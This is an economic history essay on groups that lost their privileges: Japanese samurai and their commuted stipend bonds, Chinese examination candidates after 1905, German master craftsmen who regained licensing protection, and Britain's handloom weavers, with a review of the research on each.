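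The bank figures mostly reflect the investments of very rich samurai, so they don't show that the class as a whole turned to banking. Only 27 per cent of the samurai bonds, by value, went into national banks. In 1884 about two-thirds of all the national bank capital held by samurai was in Tokyo, as were 96 per cent of the 5 per cent bonds, which went to those with the largest stipends. The historian Kozo Yamamura, whom Basco and Tang cite, found that commoners contributed more than samurai when private and informal banks are included.

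Former samurai with a few hundred yen in bonds had a harder time. Harootunian quotes a chronicle of the period about men who opened curio shops, restaurants, tea rooms and fish markets and lost their investments through inexperience or careless partners. In Okayama, officials reported in 1883 that most local samurai were out of work or doing menial jobs such as pulling rickshaws. Harootunian warns that such reports are hard to use as a measure of poverty, since some counted a man as ruined for taking work he would once have thought beneath him. Some former samurai did succeed, including Iwasaki Yatarō, who founded Mitsubishi.

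The government had other schemes besides the bonds. It lent or gave money for new industries and settled samurai on reclaimed land, with up to seven acres a family at one site in the north-east. It also recruited poor samurai as farmer-soldiers for the northern island of Hokkaido, many of them from domains that had fought for the shogun. The results were often poor. A project at Kojima Bay enlisted 144 former samurai, and by 1876 none was making a satisfactory living from the land.

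Basco and Tang tried to find out whether the bonds helped Japan to industrialize by comparing 38 prefectures from 1874 to 1940. Prefectures with many samurai received a great deal of bond money. Tokyo received about 40 yen a head, while Yamanashi received 0.14 yen. Basco and Tang examined whether output per head grew faster where bonds per head were higher, and whether early railway stations made a difference.

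They found that the bonds had no significant effect on overall growth in any period, but the bonds seem to have changed the kind of work people did. This shift appeared only in prefectures with early railways, where more bond money was associated with faster growth in services such as trade and finance, slower growth in farming, and workers leaving farming. These effects faded over the decades. Before the First World War, industry grew faster in prefectures where samurai owned more of the bank capital, again only in those with early railways.

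Basco and Tang have output figures for only one year before the conversion, so they cannot check whether these prefectures were already growing at different rates. Railways also arrived at almost the same time as the bonds, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimates measure effects on places rather than on individual samurai. A samurai in Kanazawa who sold his bonds cheaply to a merchant may have helped the local economy without benefiting himself.

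### The descendants

In the early twentieth century, men from samurai families were still much more likely than others to hold top jobs. Ichimura and colleagues used Japanese *Who's Who* volumes published between 1903 and 1939 to trace men born in 1876–78 in 37 prefectures, excluding Tokyo. Samurai families were about 5 per cent of the population but produced 31.9 per cent of the leading public servants, 26.9 per cent of the leading professionals and 11.7 per cent of the high-income managers. Relative to births, samurai sons were about ten times as likely as commoners' sons to become leading public servants, but only about three times as likely to become high-income managers.

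Schooling probably explains much of this. The domains had run schools for samurai boys, and until the 1880s almost half the pupils in the new secondary schools were from samurai families. Unlike most commoners' sons, samurai sons had no farm or business to go into.

Ichimura and colleagues tested the effect of schools directly by comparing boys who turned 13 just before their prefecture opened a second publicly funded secondary school with boys who turned 13 just after. Until 1891 the government had allowed each prefecture only one such school. The new schools raised the number of top public servants from samurai families by 79 per cent. Among commoners, the number of business managers rose by 24 per cent and the number of professionals by 23 per cent. Education helped both groups to rise, but mostly in the kind of work their families had done before 1868.

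In both groups, the increase came mostly from men whose fathers were not in *Who's Who*. This suggests that samurai as a class kept their hold on government while the families at the top changed. This measure may overstate the change, because the 1903 volume listed only 3,267 people, and a father could be important in his own town without appearing in it.

Matsumoto and Okazaki found a less steady pattern. They divided 2,980 holders of titles and official honours in the 1915 *Who's Who* into men born before the Restoration, who built their careers while the new state was taking shape, and men born afterwards. More than 60 per cent of the older group were sons of ordinary samurai. That share was much lower in the younger group, which had larger shares of sons of lords and court nobles and of sons of commoners. A father's rank under the shogun also had a stronger effect on his son's rank in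 the younger group. Matsumoto and Okazaki conclude that the reformers kept the old elite out while they were taking power and let it back in once they felt secure.

Some of this comes from how Matsumoto and Okazaki measured rank. Noble titles counted towards it and passed from father to son, so a lord's heir entered the data without having earned his place. Two of the "government elites" were young boys, one aged four. The younger men had also had less time to earn honours. With ranks from 1928 instead, the increase in the effect of a father's rank was only about a quarter as large. The decline of ordinary samurai relative to commoners is better evidence, since both had to earn their places.

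It is less clear how long the advantage lasted. Gregory Clark and Tatsuya Ishii (discussed by Ichimura and colleagues) tracked rare surnames from samurai and noble families and found them still over-represented among Japanese elites in recent years. *Samurai Descendants and Social Mobility* (Yasuda 1969) used a 1965 national survey that asked about ancestry. It found that samurai descendants still had better jobs, more education and higher incomes than other people, but that their lead was smaller than in earlier generations.

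Yasuda pointed out that some advantage would last for several generations even if ancestry no longer mattered in itself. Suppose that 60 per cent of the sons of high-status fathers reach high status, against 20 per cent of other sons, whatever their earlier ancestors did. The gap between samurai and commoner families then shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size each generation, so a gap of 50 percentage points becomes 20, then 8. Yasuda thought this effect did not fully explain the samurai advantage, because samurai descendants in a Tokyo survey were also keener on getting ahead.

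The surname study and the survey differ mainly on speed, and they covered different people. The survey covered anyone who knew of a samurai ancestor, and most of those ancestors would have been low-ranking. The surname study took its samurai names from an 1812 genealogy that favoured the higher ranks. Surnames are also an imperfect guide to descent in Japan, because families without a suitable heir often adopted one. *Elite Formation and Family Structure in Prewar Japan* (2025) analysed *Who's Who* entries from before the Second World War, which suggest that families often adopted a son as a husband for the eldest daughter. If samurai families adopted able young men whose own fathers were not samurai, those men could have helped keep the family name prominent.

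All these comparisons probably overstate somewhat how well the samurai fared. Many of the lowest-ranking warriors were registered as commoners soon after the Restoration. Ichimura and colleagues cite an estimate that former samurai were about 10 per cent of the population in the early years of the new regime, twice the share that kept their status. The poorest families were the most likely to lose it, and the comparisons count their descendants as commoners.

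No study has compared the descendants of samurai who received large bonds with those of samurai who received small ones, so nobody knows how much the buyout itself helped later generations. For most families the bonds cannot have been worth a great deal. An average holding of 363 yen might have paid a boy's school fees for a few years, and schooling may have been the best use a family could make of the money.

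## What followed when China abolished its civil service examinations

Unlike the samurai, who inherited their position, the scholars who staffed China's government earned theirs by passing examinations. The Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 until the revolution of 1911–12, abolished those examinations in September 1905 and gave scholars nothing like the bonds the samurai had received. Men who had already passed kept their titles, but the larger number who were still studying lost the career they had spent years preparing for.

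### The examination ladder

The examinations, known as *keju*, had three levels, and a man had to pass each one before he could try the next. At every level he wrote formal essays on the Confucian classics.

| Examination | Title | Average age at passing | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectural, twice every three years | Shengyuan, or licentiate | 24 | Exemption from forced labour and corporal punishment, and the right to wear a scholar's robes |
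| Provincial, every three years | Juren | About 30 | Eligibility for lower office |
| National, every three years | Jinshi | About 35 | Usually a government post, often after a long wait |

Degree holders and their families, together called the gentry, were about 2 per cent of the population. Bai's *Farewell to Confucianism* (2019) cites the historian Chung-li Chang's estimate that they received about 24 per cent of national income. Chang put an official's income at around 5,000 taels of silver a year, most of it probably from outside his salary. An unskilled labourer in Beijing earned about 33 taels a year at the time. Few of the gentry ever held office. The rest taught, worked as secretaries to officials or managed local affairs such as schools, irrigation and disaster relief.

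Almost any man could take the examinations, at any age and as often as he liked. According to *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015), at least two million men registered for each round of the prefectural examination, which had about 30,000 places. That is a pass rate of 1.5 per cent, so a man who sat ten times at average odds had about one chance in seven of passing. Poor families could rarely afford the years of study, although clans sometimes paid for a promising boy. Still, at least a third of the nineteenth-century gentry had neither a father nor a grandfather with a degree.

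### Why the court ended the examinations

By 1900 China had lost a series of wars to Western powers and Japan, and many reformers blamed an education that included no science or engineering. In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase out the examinations over about ten years, but it abandoned the plan after twenty months. Japan had just defeated Russia, and the memorial that the Empress Dowager Cixi endorsed on 2 September 1905 credited the victory to Japan's primary schools. The officials behind the memorial admitted that China had too few modern schools and no teachers for them, but argued that delay would make matters worse because students would keep hoping to pass the examinations for as long as they were held.

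Money was also a factor. Zhang Zhidong, a powerful provincial governor, had favoured gradual abolition. Following the historian Guan Xiaohong, Chu's *The longer abolition of the Chinese imperial examination system (1900s–1910s)* (2022) attributes his change of mind to a proposal by officials for an expensive rebuilding of the Beijing examination hall, which would have used up money meant for schools.

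Chu argues that 1905 was less of a clean break than historians usually suppose. From 1904 until 1911, the government granted the old titles to graduates of modern schools. It also held some special examinations for men trained under the old system. The number of registered modern schools rose from 769 in 1903 to 23,862 in 1906.

This is a fair correction, but the new route was very narrow. According to a count Chu cites, school graduates received 52 jinshi, 1,573 juren and fewer than 9,000 lower titles between 1906 and 1911. The old prefectural examinations had produced about 20,000 licentiates a year. Modern schools also charged fees, whereas the old academies had paid their scholars stipends. Rich families could send a son to study abroad, and the government also gave titles to returning students. For a candidate from an ordinary village, the change was probably about as sudden as it is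 in the traditional account.

Liu Dapeng, a member of the village gentry in Shanxi province, heard about the abolition within about ten days. Bai and Jia quote his diary from that December, when a friend told him that students in the provincial capital were joining new organisations. Liu feared that "disasters and calamities will arise from them".

### Where the revolutionaries came from

Historians had long suspected that the abolition helped to bring down the dynasty, and Bai and Jia tested this in a 2016 study in Econometrica. Because the examinations ended everywhere at once, the two researchers used the quotas to measure how much each place had lost.

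The government fixed the number of men who could pass the entry-level examination in each of 262 prefectures, the districts below the province. It had revised these quotas only once since 1724, around the time of the mid-nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion. Most counties got one of four quotas, 8, 12, 15 or 20 places, so two prefectures with similar populations could offer quite different chances of success. Bai and Jia reasoned that the abolition destroyed more hope in prefectures that had offered more places per head.

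Bai and Jia took their list of revolutionaries mainly from membership rosters that underground groups disclosed after the revolution. It covers 1,277 people from 151 prefectures who joined between 1900 and 1906. They compared how revolutionary participation changed after the abolition in prefectures with large and small quotas within the same province. They allowed for population, area, coasts and rivers, city size and whether a prefecture had a port open to foreign trade.

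After the abolition, a prefecture with roughly twice as many places per head as another (a difference of one standard deviation) was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one revolutionary in a given year. That is 48 per cent of the average chance over the whole period, which was 16 per cent. Before September 1905, prefectures with more places per head had shown no sign of becoming more likely than others to produce revolutionaries.

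The effect of the abolition is hard to distinguish from that of the founding of the Revolutionary Alliance, the largest group, which was formed only weeks earlier, in August 1905, and took in most of that year's recruits. Bai and Jia checked the months separately and found that quotas did not predict who joined in July and August but did afterwards. This helps tell the two effects apart, but two months of early members is limited evidence. The rosters also stop in 1906, so the main result covers only the first sixteen months after the abolition, not the six years before the dynasty fell.

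The evidence for 1911 comes from a map of early uprisings that a Tokyo newspaper printed on 3 November, three weeks after a revolt in the city of Wuchang set off the revolution. Areas with twice as many exam places per head had a five-percentage-point higher chance of an uprising, a difference equal to about a third of the average chance. This evidence is weaker because it covers a single moment, with no earlier period for comparison.

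Bai and Jia tested whether places with generous quotas were simply more rebellious by looking at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christianity. They found no relation between quotas and where it broke out, which rules out a general tendency to revolt. But most Boxers were landless peasants, so the test doesn't rule out differences in the politics of educated men, which are the main concern.

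Their two instruments are a better answer. An instrument here is something that shifted the quotas but should have had no other connection with revolution. The first is the number of small rivers in a prefecture, given their total length. Counties tended to form around small rivers, and each county got its own quota, so more rivers meant more places. Qingzhou and Xuzhou, for example, each had about four million people, but Qingzhou had 21 small rivers, 11 counties and 195 places, while Xuzhou had 18 rivers, 8 counties and 167 places. The second is a short-run change in how many men from a prefecture passed the national examination before the quota system began in 1425. A chance increase in those years raised a prefecture's quota for centuries.

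With both instruments, the estimated effect is more than twice as large as with the simpler method. Bai and Jia think the simpler method understates the effect because well-connected prefectures had high quotas and could still get their men into office after 1905. The river instrument is open to doubt, though, because more counties also meant more magistrates and county offices, which could have affected politics in other ways.

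### Why lost prospects fit best

Bai and Jia considered four explanations. The abolition might have revealed that the state was weakening. Existing degree holders might have resisted it. Commoners who had hoped to rise might have turned against the dynasty. Modern education, which was spreading at the same time, might have made people revolutionaries.

They found little evidence for the idea of a weakening state. Tax revenues changed no differently in provinces with generous quotas, and prefectures that mattered more to the government did not react more strongly. Earlier blows to the dynasty's authority, such as the defeat by Japan in 1895, had no similar effect in Guangdong, the only province whose records go back far enough.

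Modern education did matter, since prefectures with more students in Japan produced more revolutionaries. But they did so before 1905 as well as after, so Bai and Jia conclude that it cannot explain the change. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because Bai's later study found that prefectures with generous quotas sent more students to Japan once the examinations had ended, and the Revolutionary Alliance, founded in Tokyo, recruited among Chinese students there. Some young men may have lost their prospects at home, gone to Japan to find new ones and met the revolutionaries there. This was probably a minor route, since allowing for the number of students in Japan reduces the estimated effect of quotas by little more than a tenth.

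Revolutionaries were more common where the entry-level quota was higher, but not where there were more jinshi or senior officials per head. This is evidence against resistance by degree holders. Men at the top could also adapt, since the new system favoured people with money and connections. But a high entry-level quota meant more licentiates as well as more hopeful candidates, and licentiates, though already members of the gentry, had also lost the chance of office. The figures don't show which of the two groups the revolutionaries came from. The median age in the Revolutionary Alliance was 24, the average age for passing the first examination, which fits either group. Bai and Jia (2016) call the people who lost out "would-be elites", which could also describe either.

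The remaining explanation, lost prospects, has some direct support. In 1904 prefectures with generous quotas produced more new jinshi. By 1907, when the government was giving equivalent titles to graduates of foreign universities, the link had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Bai and Jia put the argument into a simple model, in which a commoner joins a revolution if

p × λ × (η₁ − η₀) × (w₁ − w₀) > his personal cost of joining

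Here p is the share of other people who join and λ is how easily they can organise. The chance of entering the elite is η₁ after a successful revolution and η₀ under the existing order, and w₁ − w₀ is the gap in income between the elite and everyone else. Abolition lowered η₀, most of all where quotas had been generous, so revolution became more attractive there. The model also implies a stronger effect where people could organise easily. Consistent with this, Bai and Jia found a weaker effect in prefectures divided between several dialects.

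I think two limits of this evidence matter most. Bai and Jia know where the revolutionaries came from but don't know, for most of them, whether they had ever sat an examination. The revolutionaries were also a very small group. The rosters name 1,277 people, fewer than one for every 1,500 of the two million men who competed in each round. Lost prospects seem to have made revolt more likely, but very few of the men who lost them revolted.

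A comparison between prefectures also can't be used to determine whether the dynasty would have survived if it had kept the examinations. It measures how much more revolutionary one place became than another, so it misses any effect the abolition had on the whole country equally. Sun Yat-sen had founded the first of these revolutionary groups in 1894, eleven years before the abolition. The Qing also faced foreign debts and widespread resentment of its Manchu rulers, and the men who began the Wuchang revolt were soldiers in its own modern army. Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary leader, later asked who would have followed the revolution if the examinations had continued, clearly implying that nobody would have, but he could not have known this.

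### Local elites with no promotion to hope for

The abolition also changed how existing degree holders behaved. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how local elites collected the surtaxes that paid for local services. Under the old system the state supervised them, and a man who stole could lose his right to compete for a higher degree. That gave him a reason to be honest, much as Allen's British aristocrats behaved well because they had a place in society to lose. After 1905 the gentry still collected the surtaxes, but there was no higher degree to compete for.

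Hao and colleagues counted protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911 and found that they increased more in prefectures where the examinations had offered better prospects of promotion. Bai and Jia studied revolutionaries who wanted to overthrow the dynasty, whereas these protesters were angry with the gentry, who had kept their local power but had less reason to use it well.

Protests are an indirect measure of bad government, because people may protest against a heavy tax even when an honest man collects it. In the same years, the court was telling localities to pay for new schools and police. However, the new taxes could explain the result only if they rose faster in the prefectures with better prospects. The finding also complicates the idea that the scholars had become redundant. The court had stopped recruiting them through examinations, but it still relied on them to run the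 countryside, and it had given up its cheapest way of controlling their conduct.

### New careers and lasting effects

Many educated men found other things to do. Bai used the same quotas to study two of the alternatives, founding modern firms and studying in Japan. He counted only private firms with machinery and more than 30 employees. After the abolition, a prefecture with about twice as many examination places per head as another gained roughly 0.23 more such firms and 0.66 more students in Japan each year. The results held when he used a Ming dynasty tax rule to address the possibility that richer or better-connected places had higher quotas. The rule classed prefectures as important if they owed more than 150,000 units of grain in tax, and those just above the line later got higher quotas than those just below it.

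The students who went to Japan after the abolition also seem to have been more able. Before it, Chinese students took an average of 4.7 years after arriving to get into a Japanese school or university. Afterwards they took 2.5 years, and the average fell most among students from prefectures with generous quotas. Bai interprets this to mean that the examinations had kept the most talented men in China studying the classics. Students may also have arrived better prepared as modern schools spread in China, but that would not by itself explain why the improvement was greatest where quotas had been most generous.

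Losing the examinations led some candidates into revolution and others into business or study abroad. The numbers are small in every case, and no one has traced what became of the great majority of candidates.

The examinations' effect on education outlasted the degrees. Chen, Kung and Ma (2020), in *Long Live Keju! The Persistent Effects of China's Civil Examination System*, compared 278 prefectures and found that having twice as many jinshi per 10,000 people in the Ming and Qing periods was associated with 8.5 per cent more years of schooling in 2010. That is about nine extra months for someone who would otherwise have had nine years. They attribute the link to family culture, educational infrastructure and social ties, and to a lesser extent to political elites.

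This result shows persistence in places, whereas the samurai studies followed people. A prefecture can keep its respect for schooling while the old scholar families lose everything, so we can't infer from it how the scholars' own descendants fared. Studies also disagree about the effect on business. *Understanding the long-term effects of Keju* (Li and Wang, 2022) found that people in prefectures with many jinshi are less likely to start businesses today, while Shi found that the examinations increased innovation and the creation of new firms.

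## How German master craftsmen won back protection after the guilds

German master craftsmen, like Chinese scholars, lost their privileges through changes in the law. The scholars never got their examinations back, but by 1953 the craftsmen had persuaded several very different governments to restore many of their privileges. From that year, a West German baker or electrician normally needed a master's certificate to open a business, even though factories had long since taken over much of what craftsmen once made.

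### What a guild controlled

A craft guild was an association of masters, the men who owned the workshops. A boy spent several years as an apprentice for little or no pay, then worked for wages as a journeyman, often moving from town to town, before he could apply to become a master. The guild decided who could start, how long each stage lasted and who became a master. In most European towns, nobody could legally practise a guild's trade without its licence.

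Guilds also inspected goods, capped wages and often limited how much each master could produce. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) adds that they kept prices above the competitive level. Town courts helped enforce the rules. In 1669 a court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage for letting a female servant weave. Most guilds excluded women other than masters' widows, and they usually excluded Jews and anyone who could not afford the fees. In eighteenth-century Paris, the furriers charged even a master's son a fee equal to more than nine years' wages.

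### Did guilds do anything useful?

The economic historian S. R. Epstein argued in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) that guilds existed mainly to make training possible. A new apprentice took up his master's time and made up for it only once he was skilled, and by then he could run off and earn more elsewhere. A master could cheat too, by using the boy as a cheap servant and teaching him very little. The guild held both to the contract. Epstein pointed out that the earliest references to craft guilds always concern apprenticeship. He also doubted that guilds were effective monopolies, since in Vienna in 1736 only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild.

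Sheilagh Ogilvie, the leading critic of this view, thinks guilds mostly protected their members' incomes at the expense of customers and outsiders. She observes that worsted weavers and scythe makers had guilds in many parts of Germany but not in many parts of England, where people learned the same skills anyway. Guilds also admitted many untrained men. Among the new masters admitted by the ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen, more than half were masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship, and fewer than a tenth had completed a guild apprenticeship.

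Epstein took the guilds' survival for more than five hundred years as a sign that they were useful. Ogilvie answered that masters shared their profits with the rulers who enforced their monopoly, so guilds could last for centuries while making everyone else poorer. Epstein (2008) later objected, in *Craft guilds in the pre-modern economy*, that Ogilvie's main case, the worsted weavers of Württemberg, was not typical of European industry. Ogilvie (2008) replied, in *Rehabilitating the guilds*, that she had compared this case with other industries across Europe and found no link between guilds and good quality.

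In *Access to the Trade*, Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020) tested how closed the guilds were, using records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21. Most masters and apprentices were either immigrants or locals unrelated to a member, especially in larger towns. This is evidence against the view that guilds mainly admitted members' relatives. But the records list only the people who got in, nearly all of them men, and leave out those the guilds rejected and those who never applied because of the fees.

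Ogilvie has the better case that guilds were unnecessary, because successful industries trained people without them. A weaker version of Epstein's claim is still plausible: guilds did some useful training while also protecting their members. This matters for Germany because governments there restored the masters' control over training long before their control over who could open a business.

### Two abolitions

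Epstein also argued that guilds ended because governments abolished them to remove a rival authority, not because of competition. In France the revolutionary National Assembly abolished them in a single law. Its spokesman, the baron d'Allarde, called the right to work one of the first rights of man, but he also wanted the state to repay the masters. Allarde wrote in *Rapport de M. d'Allarde, au nom du comité des contributions publiques* (1791) that the committee treated a master's entry payment as an investment that would benefit him for thirty years, which was longer than a man starting in a trade could usually expect to live. The committee preferred to pay too much rather than too little.

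The final terms appear in the *Texte du décret sur les patentes*, in the Archives parlementaires, the printed record of the French assemblies. A master who had joined since 4 August 1789, the night the Assembly voted to end feudal privileges, got back everything he had paid to the Treasury. Anyone who had joined earlier lost one-thirtieth for each year he had enjoyed his privilege, but never more than two-thirds in all:

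share refunded = 1 − (years as a master ÷ 30), with a minimum of one-third

Someone who had been a master for ten years would therefore get back two-thirds, and someone who had been one for twenty years or more would get back a third. The refund covered only payments to the Treasury, on an official scale dating from 1776. It did not cover the future income that the monopoly would have brought masters, or the money they had spent on guild ceremonies, including a banquet that, by Allarde's account, could cost a year's earnings. Like the British officers of 1871, French masters had a claim to compensation because they had paid the state for a privilege.

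From April 1791 anyone could take up almost any trade by buying an annual licence, which cost most businesses between 10 and 15 per cent of the rent on their home and premises. The Archives parlementaires show that officials were still settling masters' claims at the end of September. The fund responsible paid in assignats, the Revolution's paper money. These lost nearly all their value over the next five years, so a master who was paid late or kept the notes may have got very little.

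Prussia moved more gradually than France. Its government badly needed revenue after Napoleon defeated the country in 1806, and an edict of 1810 opened most trades to anyone who bought a licence. Prussia compensated the owners of some saleable trading rights, but ordinary masters got no refund like the one in France. They could, however, keep their guilds as voluntary associations, whereas France's Le Chapelier law of June 1791 had banned associations of people in the same trade, including masters.

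Prussian masters were still organised when the government began to restore some of their protection. In 1845 a new trade code extended freedom of trade across the kingdom, but in 42 trades only masters who had proved their competence could train apprentices. During the revolution of 1848, craftsmen held a congress in Frankfurt and demanded an end to free entry. To keep them away from the revolutionaries, the Prussian government in February 1849 required an examination or other proof of skill in about seventy trades. Officials enforced the rules unevenly, and liberals regained influence in the 1860s. The North German Confederation adopted freedom of trade in 1869, and the new German Empire had extended it to the southern states by 1873.

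The French masters never won back comparable protection. *From Artisan to Worker* (Fitzsimmons, 2010) describes decades of debate about restoring the guilds, which some officials and deputies supported, but no government restored them comprehensively. The difference in organisation probably helps explain this, although France also had stronger reasons to associate guilds with the old regime.

### Protection returns, one law at a time

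German craftsmen began campaigning against freedom of trade almost as soon as it arrived. Laws passed over the next eighty years gave them back much of what they had lost.

| Year | What the law changed |
|---|---|
| 1881 | Guilds became public bodies with responsibility for apprenticeship |
| 1884 | Authorities could stop masters outside a guild from taking apprentices |
| 1897 | Chambers of crafts represented the trades, and a majority of local masters could vote to make guild membership compulsory |
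| 1908 | Only holders of a master's certificate could train apprentices |
| 1935 | Only holders of a master's certificate could open a craft business |
| 1953 | The Crafts Code made the 1935 requirement uniform across West Germany |

Under the 1908 rule, which Germans call the "small" certificate of competence, a carpenter without a certificate could still run a workshop, though without apprentices. The 1935 rule, the "great" certificate, normally barred him from starting one at all. Craftsmen had been demanding the great certificate since the 1880s. A majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament, voted for it in 1890, but the German state governments, which had to agree, let the bill fail.

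Masters never recovered the full powers of the old guilds. The 1897 law forbade compulsory guilds to fix their members' prices, and no law could make customers buy from craftsmen. Factories ruined most German nail makers and handloom weavers regardless of the rules about certificates, while builders, butchers and bakers kept their customers and electricians gained new ones. In the trades that survived, the laws determined who could run a workshop. This gave German masters much more than Britain's handloom weavers got, because the weavers had no such political allies.

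### What craftsmen offered, and where it led

Shulamit Volkov's *The rise of popular antimodernism in Germany* (1978) is the standard account of how craftsmen found their allies. It covers urban master artisans between 1873 and 1896, when a long economic slump coincided with rapid industrialisation. In her account, the masters were looking for political allies as well as customers. They turned against the liberals, who had introduced freedom of trade, and the socialists, who were organising their journeymen. Some joined antisemitic campaigns.

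All adult men, including master craftsmen, could vote for the Reichstag, and the Conservatives, a party dominated by Prussian landowners, had few natural supporters in the towns. The Social Democrats won more votes than any other party in 1890. A master baker who owned his shop, employed two journeymen and disliked both socialists and department stores was an attractive recruit. In 1892 the Conservatives adopted a programme that called for the certificate of competence and stronger guilds, and attacked Jewish influence in German life. The Catholic Centre Party also courted craftsmen. Craft protection cost the Treasury very little, and far less than the samurai's bonds had cost Japan's government, because the burden fell on customers and would-be competitors.

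Volkov goes further and treats the artisans' mood as one of the social origins of Nazism. Statistical studies of the 1930–33 elections give this some support, since they suggest that self-employed people, including craftsmen, moved to the Nazis more than most groups did. Many craft leaders welcomed the new regime, which made guild membership compulsory and then granted the great certificate.

Lost guild privileges are not a very convincing explanation for craftsmen's support for the Nazis. Craftsmen had much more legal protection in 1930 than in 1880, so resentment at losing it should have faded, and they had newer grievances from the inflation of 1923 and the Depression. Catholic craftsmen had lost the same privileges as Protestant ones, yet Catholic districts were much less likely to vote Nazi, which suggests that existing party and church loyalties mattered a great deal. Researchers also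 have to infer how craftsmen voted from district results. Unlike the guild campaigners of the 1880s, the Nazi movement embraced new technology and mass politics. In 1939 the regime began closing thousands of small workshops to free labour for the arms industry.

Events after 1945 also count against a fixed link between craft protection and the far right. The American occupation authorities, who regarded compulsory certificates as undemocratic and bad for competition, introduced almost complete freedom of trade in their zone at the start of 1949. Craftsmen fought this by lobbying a democratic parliament, and the Crafts Code of 1953 passed with support from both Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. McKitrick's *From Craftsmen to Capitalists* describes how craftsmen recast their traditions and allied with former opponents. They had now obtained protection from an emperor's ministers, a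 dictatorship and a democracy. Their demands had stayed much the same while their allies changed, so their early alliance with the right seems to have rested more on a need for help than on settled political beliefs.

### Removing the certificate in 2004

By 2003 unemployment was high, and a centre-left government wanted more people to start businesses. It also faced pressure from a European Court of Justice ruling. The German authorities had fined an architect for hiring a Dutch flooring firm that was not on the crafts register, and in 2000 the court held that registration must not delay or complicate work by qualified firms from other member states. The government proposed to keep the certificate compulsory in only 29 of 94 trades. The Christian Democrats, who could block the reform in the upper house, bargained the number up to 41. The other 53, including tilers, tailors and photographers,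 opened to everyone on 1 January 2004.

Because the law changed for some trades and not others, economists could compare the two groups. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change after 2004 in the trades that still required the certificate from the change in the deregulated trades. The result is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. But the reform also let experienced journeymen open businesses in most of the 41 protected trades, so the rules loosened somewhat for the comparison group too.

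The number of tile-laying firms rose roughly fivefold within about a decade of the reform. New entrants were disproportionately people without formal training, and by one estimate the reform brought more than 107,000 additional migrants into the crafts. Some of the growth came from the enlargement of the European Union. Ten countries joined in May 2004, and for several years many of their citizens could work freely in Germany only if they were self-employed. A Polish tiler could now legally open a business in Germany while it was still difficult to take a job with a German firm.

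The effect on wages was much smaller, and studies disagree about whether wages changed at all. *Occupational Licensing*, from the Mannheim research centre MZES, reports an analysis of social security records that found no effect on average wages or employment. *Economic consequences of occupational deregulation* also used administrative records, comparing employees in the two groups of trades before and after the reform, and found that wages fell in the deregulated trades. Its explanation is that masters protected by a legal barrier earned extra profits and shared some of them with their staff. Workers who could credibly threaten to leave and set up on their own had more bargaining power. Fredriksen (2020), in *Does occupational licensing impact incomes?*, describes the effects on employees' incomes found in earlier studies as significant but small. If the certificate had been raising wages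 a great deal, removing it should have produced a larger and more consistent fall.

The clearest harm was to training. Runst and Thomä (2018) used data on the whole German crafts sector and found that the reform reduced vocational training in the affected trades. They used difference-in-differences and a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of protected trades chosen to resemble the deregulated ones before 2004. They could not rule out every other explanation, but the finding makes sense because many of the new firms had only one person, who lacked the time or qualification to teach an apprentice.

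This gives Epstein's side of the guild debate some modern support, because a rule that restricted competition also seems to have kept masters training. It does not show that the restriction was worthwhile, because some of the lost training may have mattered only because the law required a certificate, and customers gained a wider choice of tradesmen.

Craft associations used the decline in training and complaints about poor workmanship to campaign for the certificate's return. In February 2020 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats made it compulsory again in twelve trades, including tiling, parquet laying and organ building. Firms that had opened without one could carry on, but newcomers had to qualify first, so the law shielded tilers already in business from new competitors.

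## How Britain's handloom weavers lost their trade without compensation

Britain's cotton weavers had very little of what kept German master craftsmen in business. They had no certificate and no guild to enforce one, and a newcomer could learn to weave plain cotton in a few weeks. Most of them worked at home on a handloom, which one person operates by hand and foot, and merchants paid them by the piece. In the 1790s they lived well for working people. By 1830 they were among the poorest workers in the country, and neither their employers nor the state compensated them.

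### Spinning machines made weavers scarce

According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn for weaving took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, about 2,000 after Samuel Crompton introduced his spinning mule around 1780, and 300 by about 1795. The machines put many home spinners out of work, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful, and no machine could yet weave it well. Merchants competed for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving. Later accounts describe weavers of the 1780s and 1790s earning 40 shillings for a four-day week.

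The power loom had existed since the 1780s, but in the first decade of the nineteenth century it was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two improved power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a man at home. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

The best series for employment and pay comes from the statistician George Henry Wood, who published it in 1910.

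| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

By Wood's figures, the average handloom weaver earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Factory workers earned a little over 120 pence in both 1806 and 1820, so in fourteen years the weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning about a fifth less. By the early 1860s so few handloom weavers remained that their average pay is a poor measure of what had happened to the trade.

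Other records also show weavers' earnings falling, but the amounts differ. A parliamentary committee of 1835 put earnings around 1800 at nearly 27 shillings a week, well below the 40 shillings given in later accounts. Near Oldham, a weaver earned 9 shillings for a 63-hour week in 1820 and 5 shillings in 1830, a steeper fall than in Wood's averages. Near Colne, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833, of which more than 4 went on rent, loom repairs and similar costs. Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 book is the standard history of the trade, warned that output varied greatly between weavers and that people asking Parliament for help had a reason to exaggerate.

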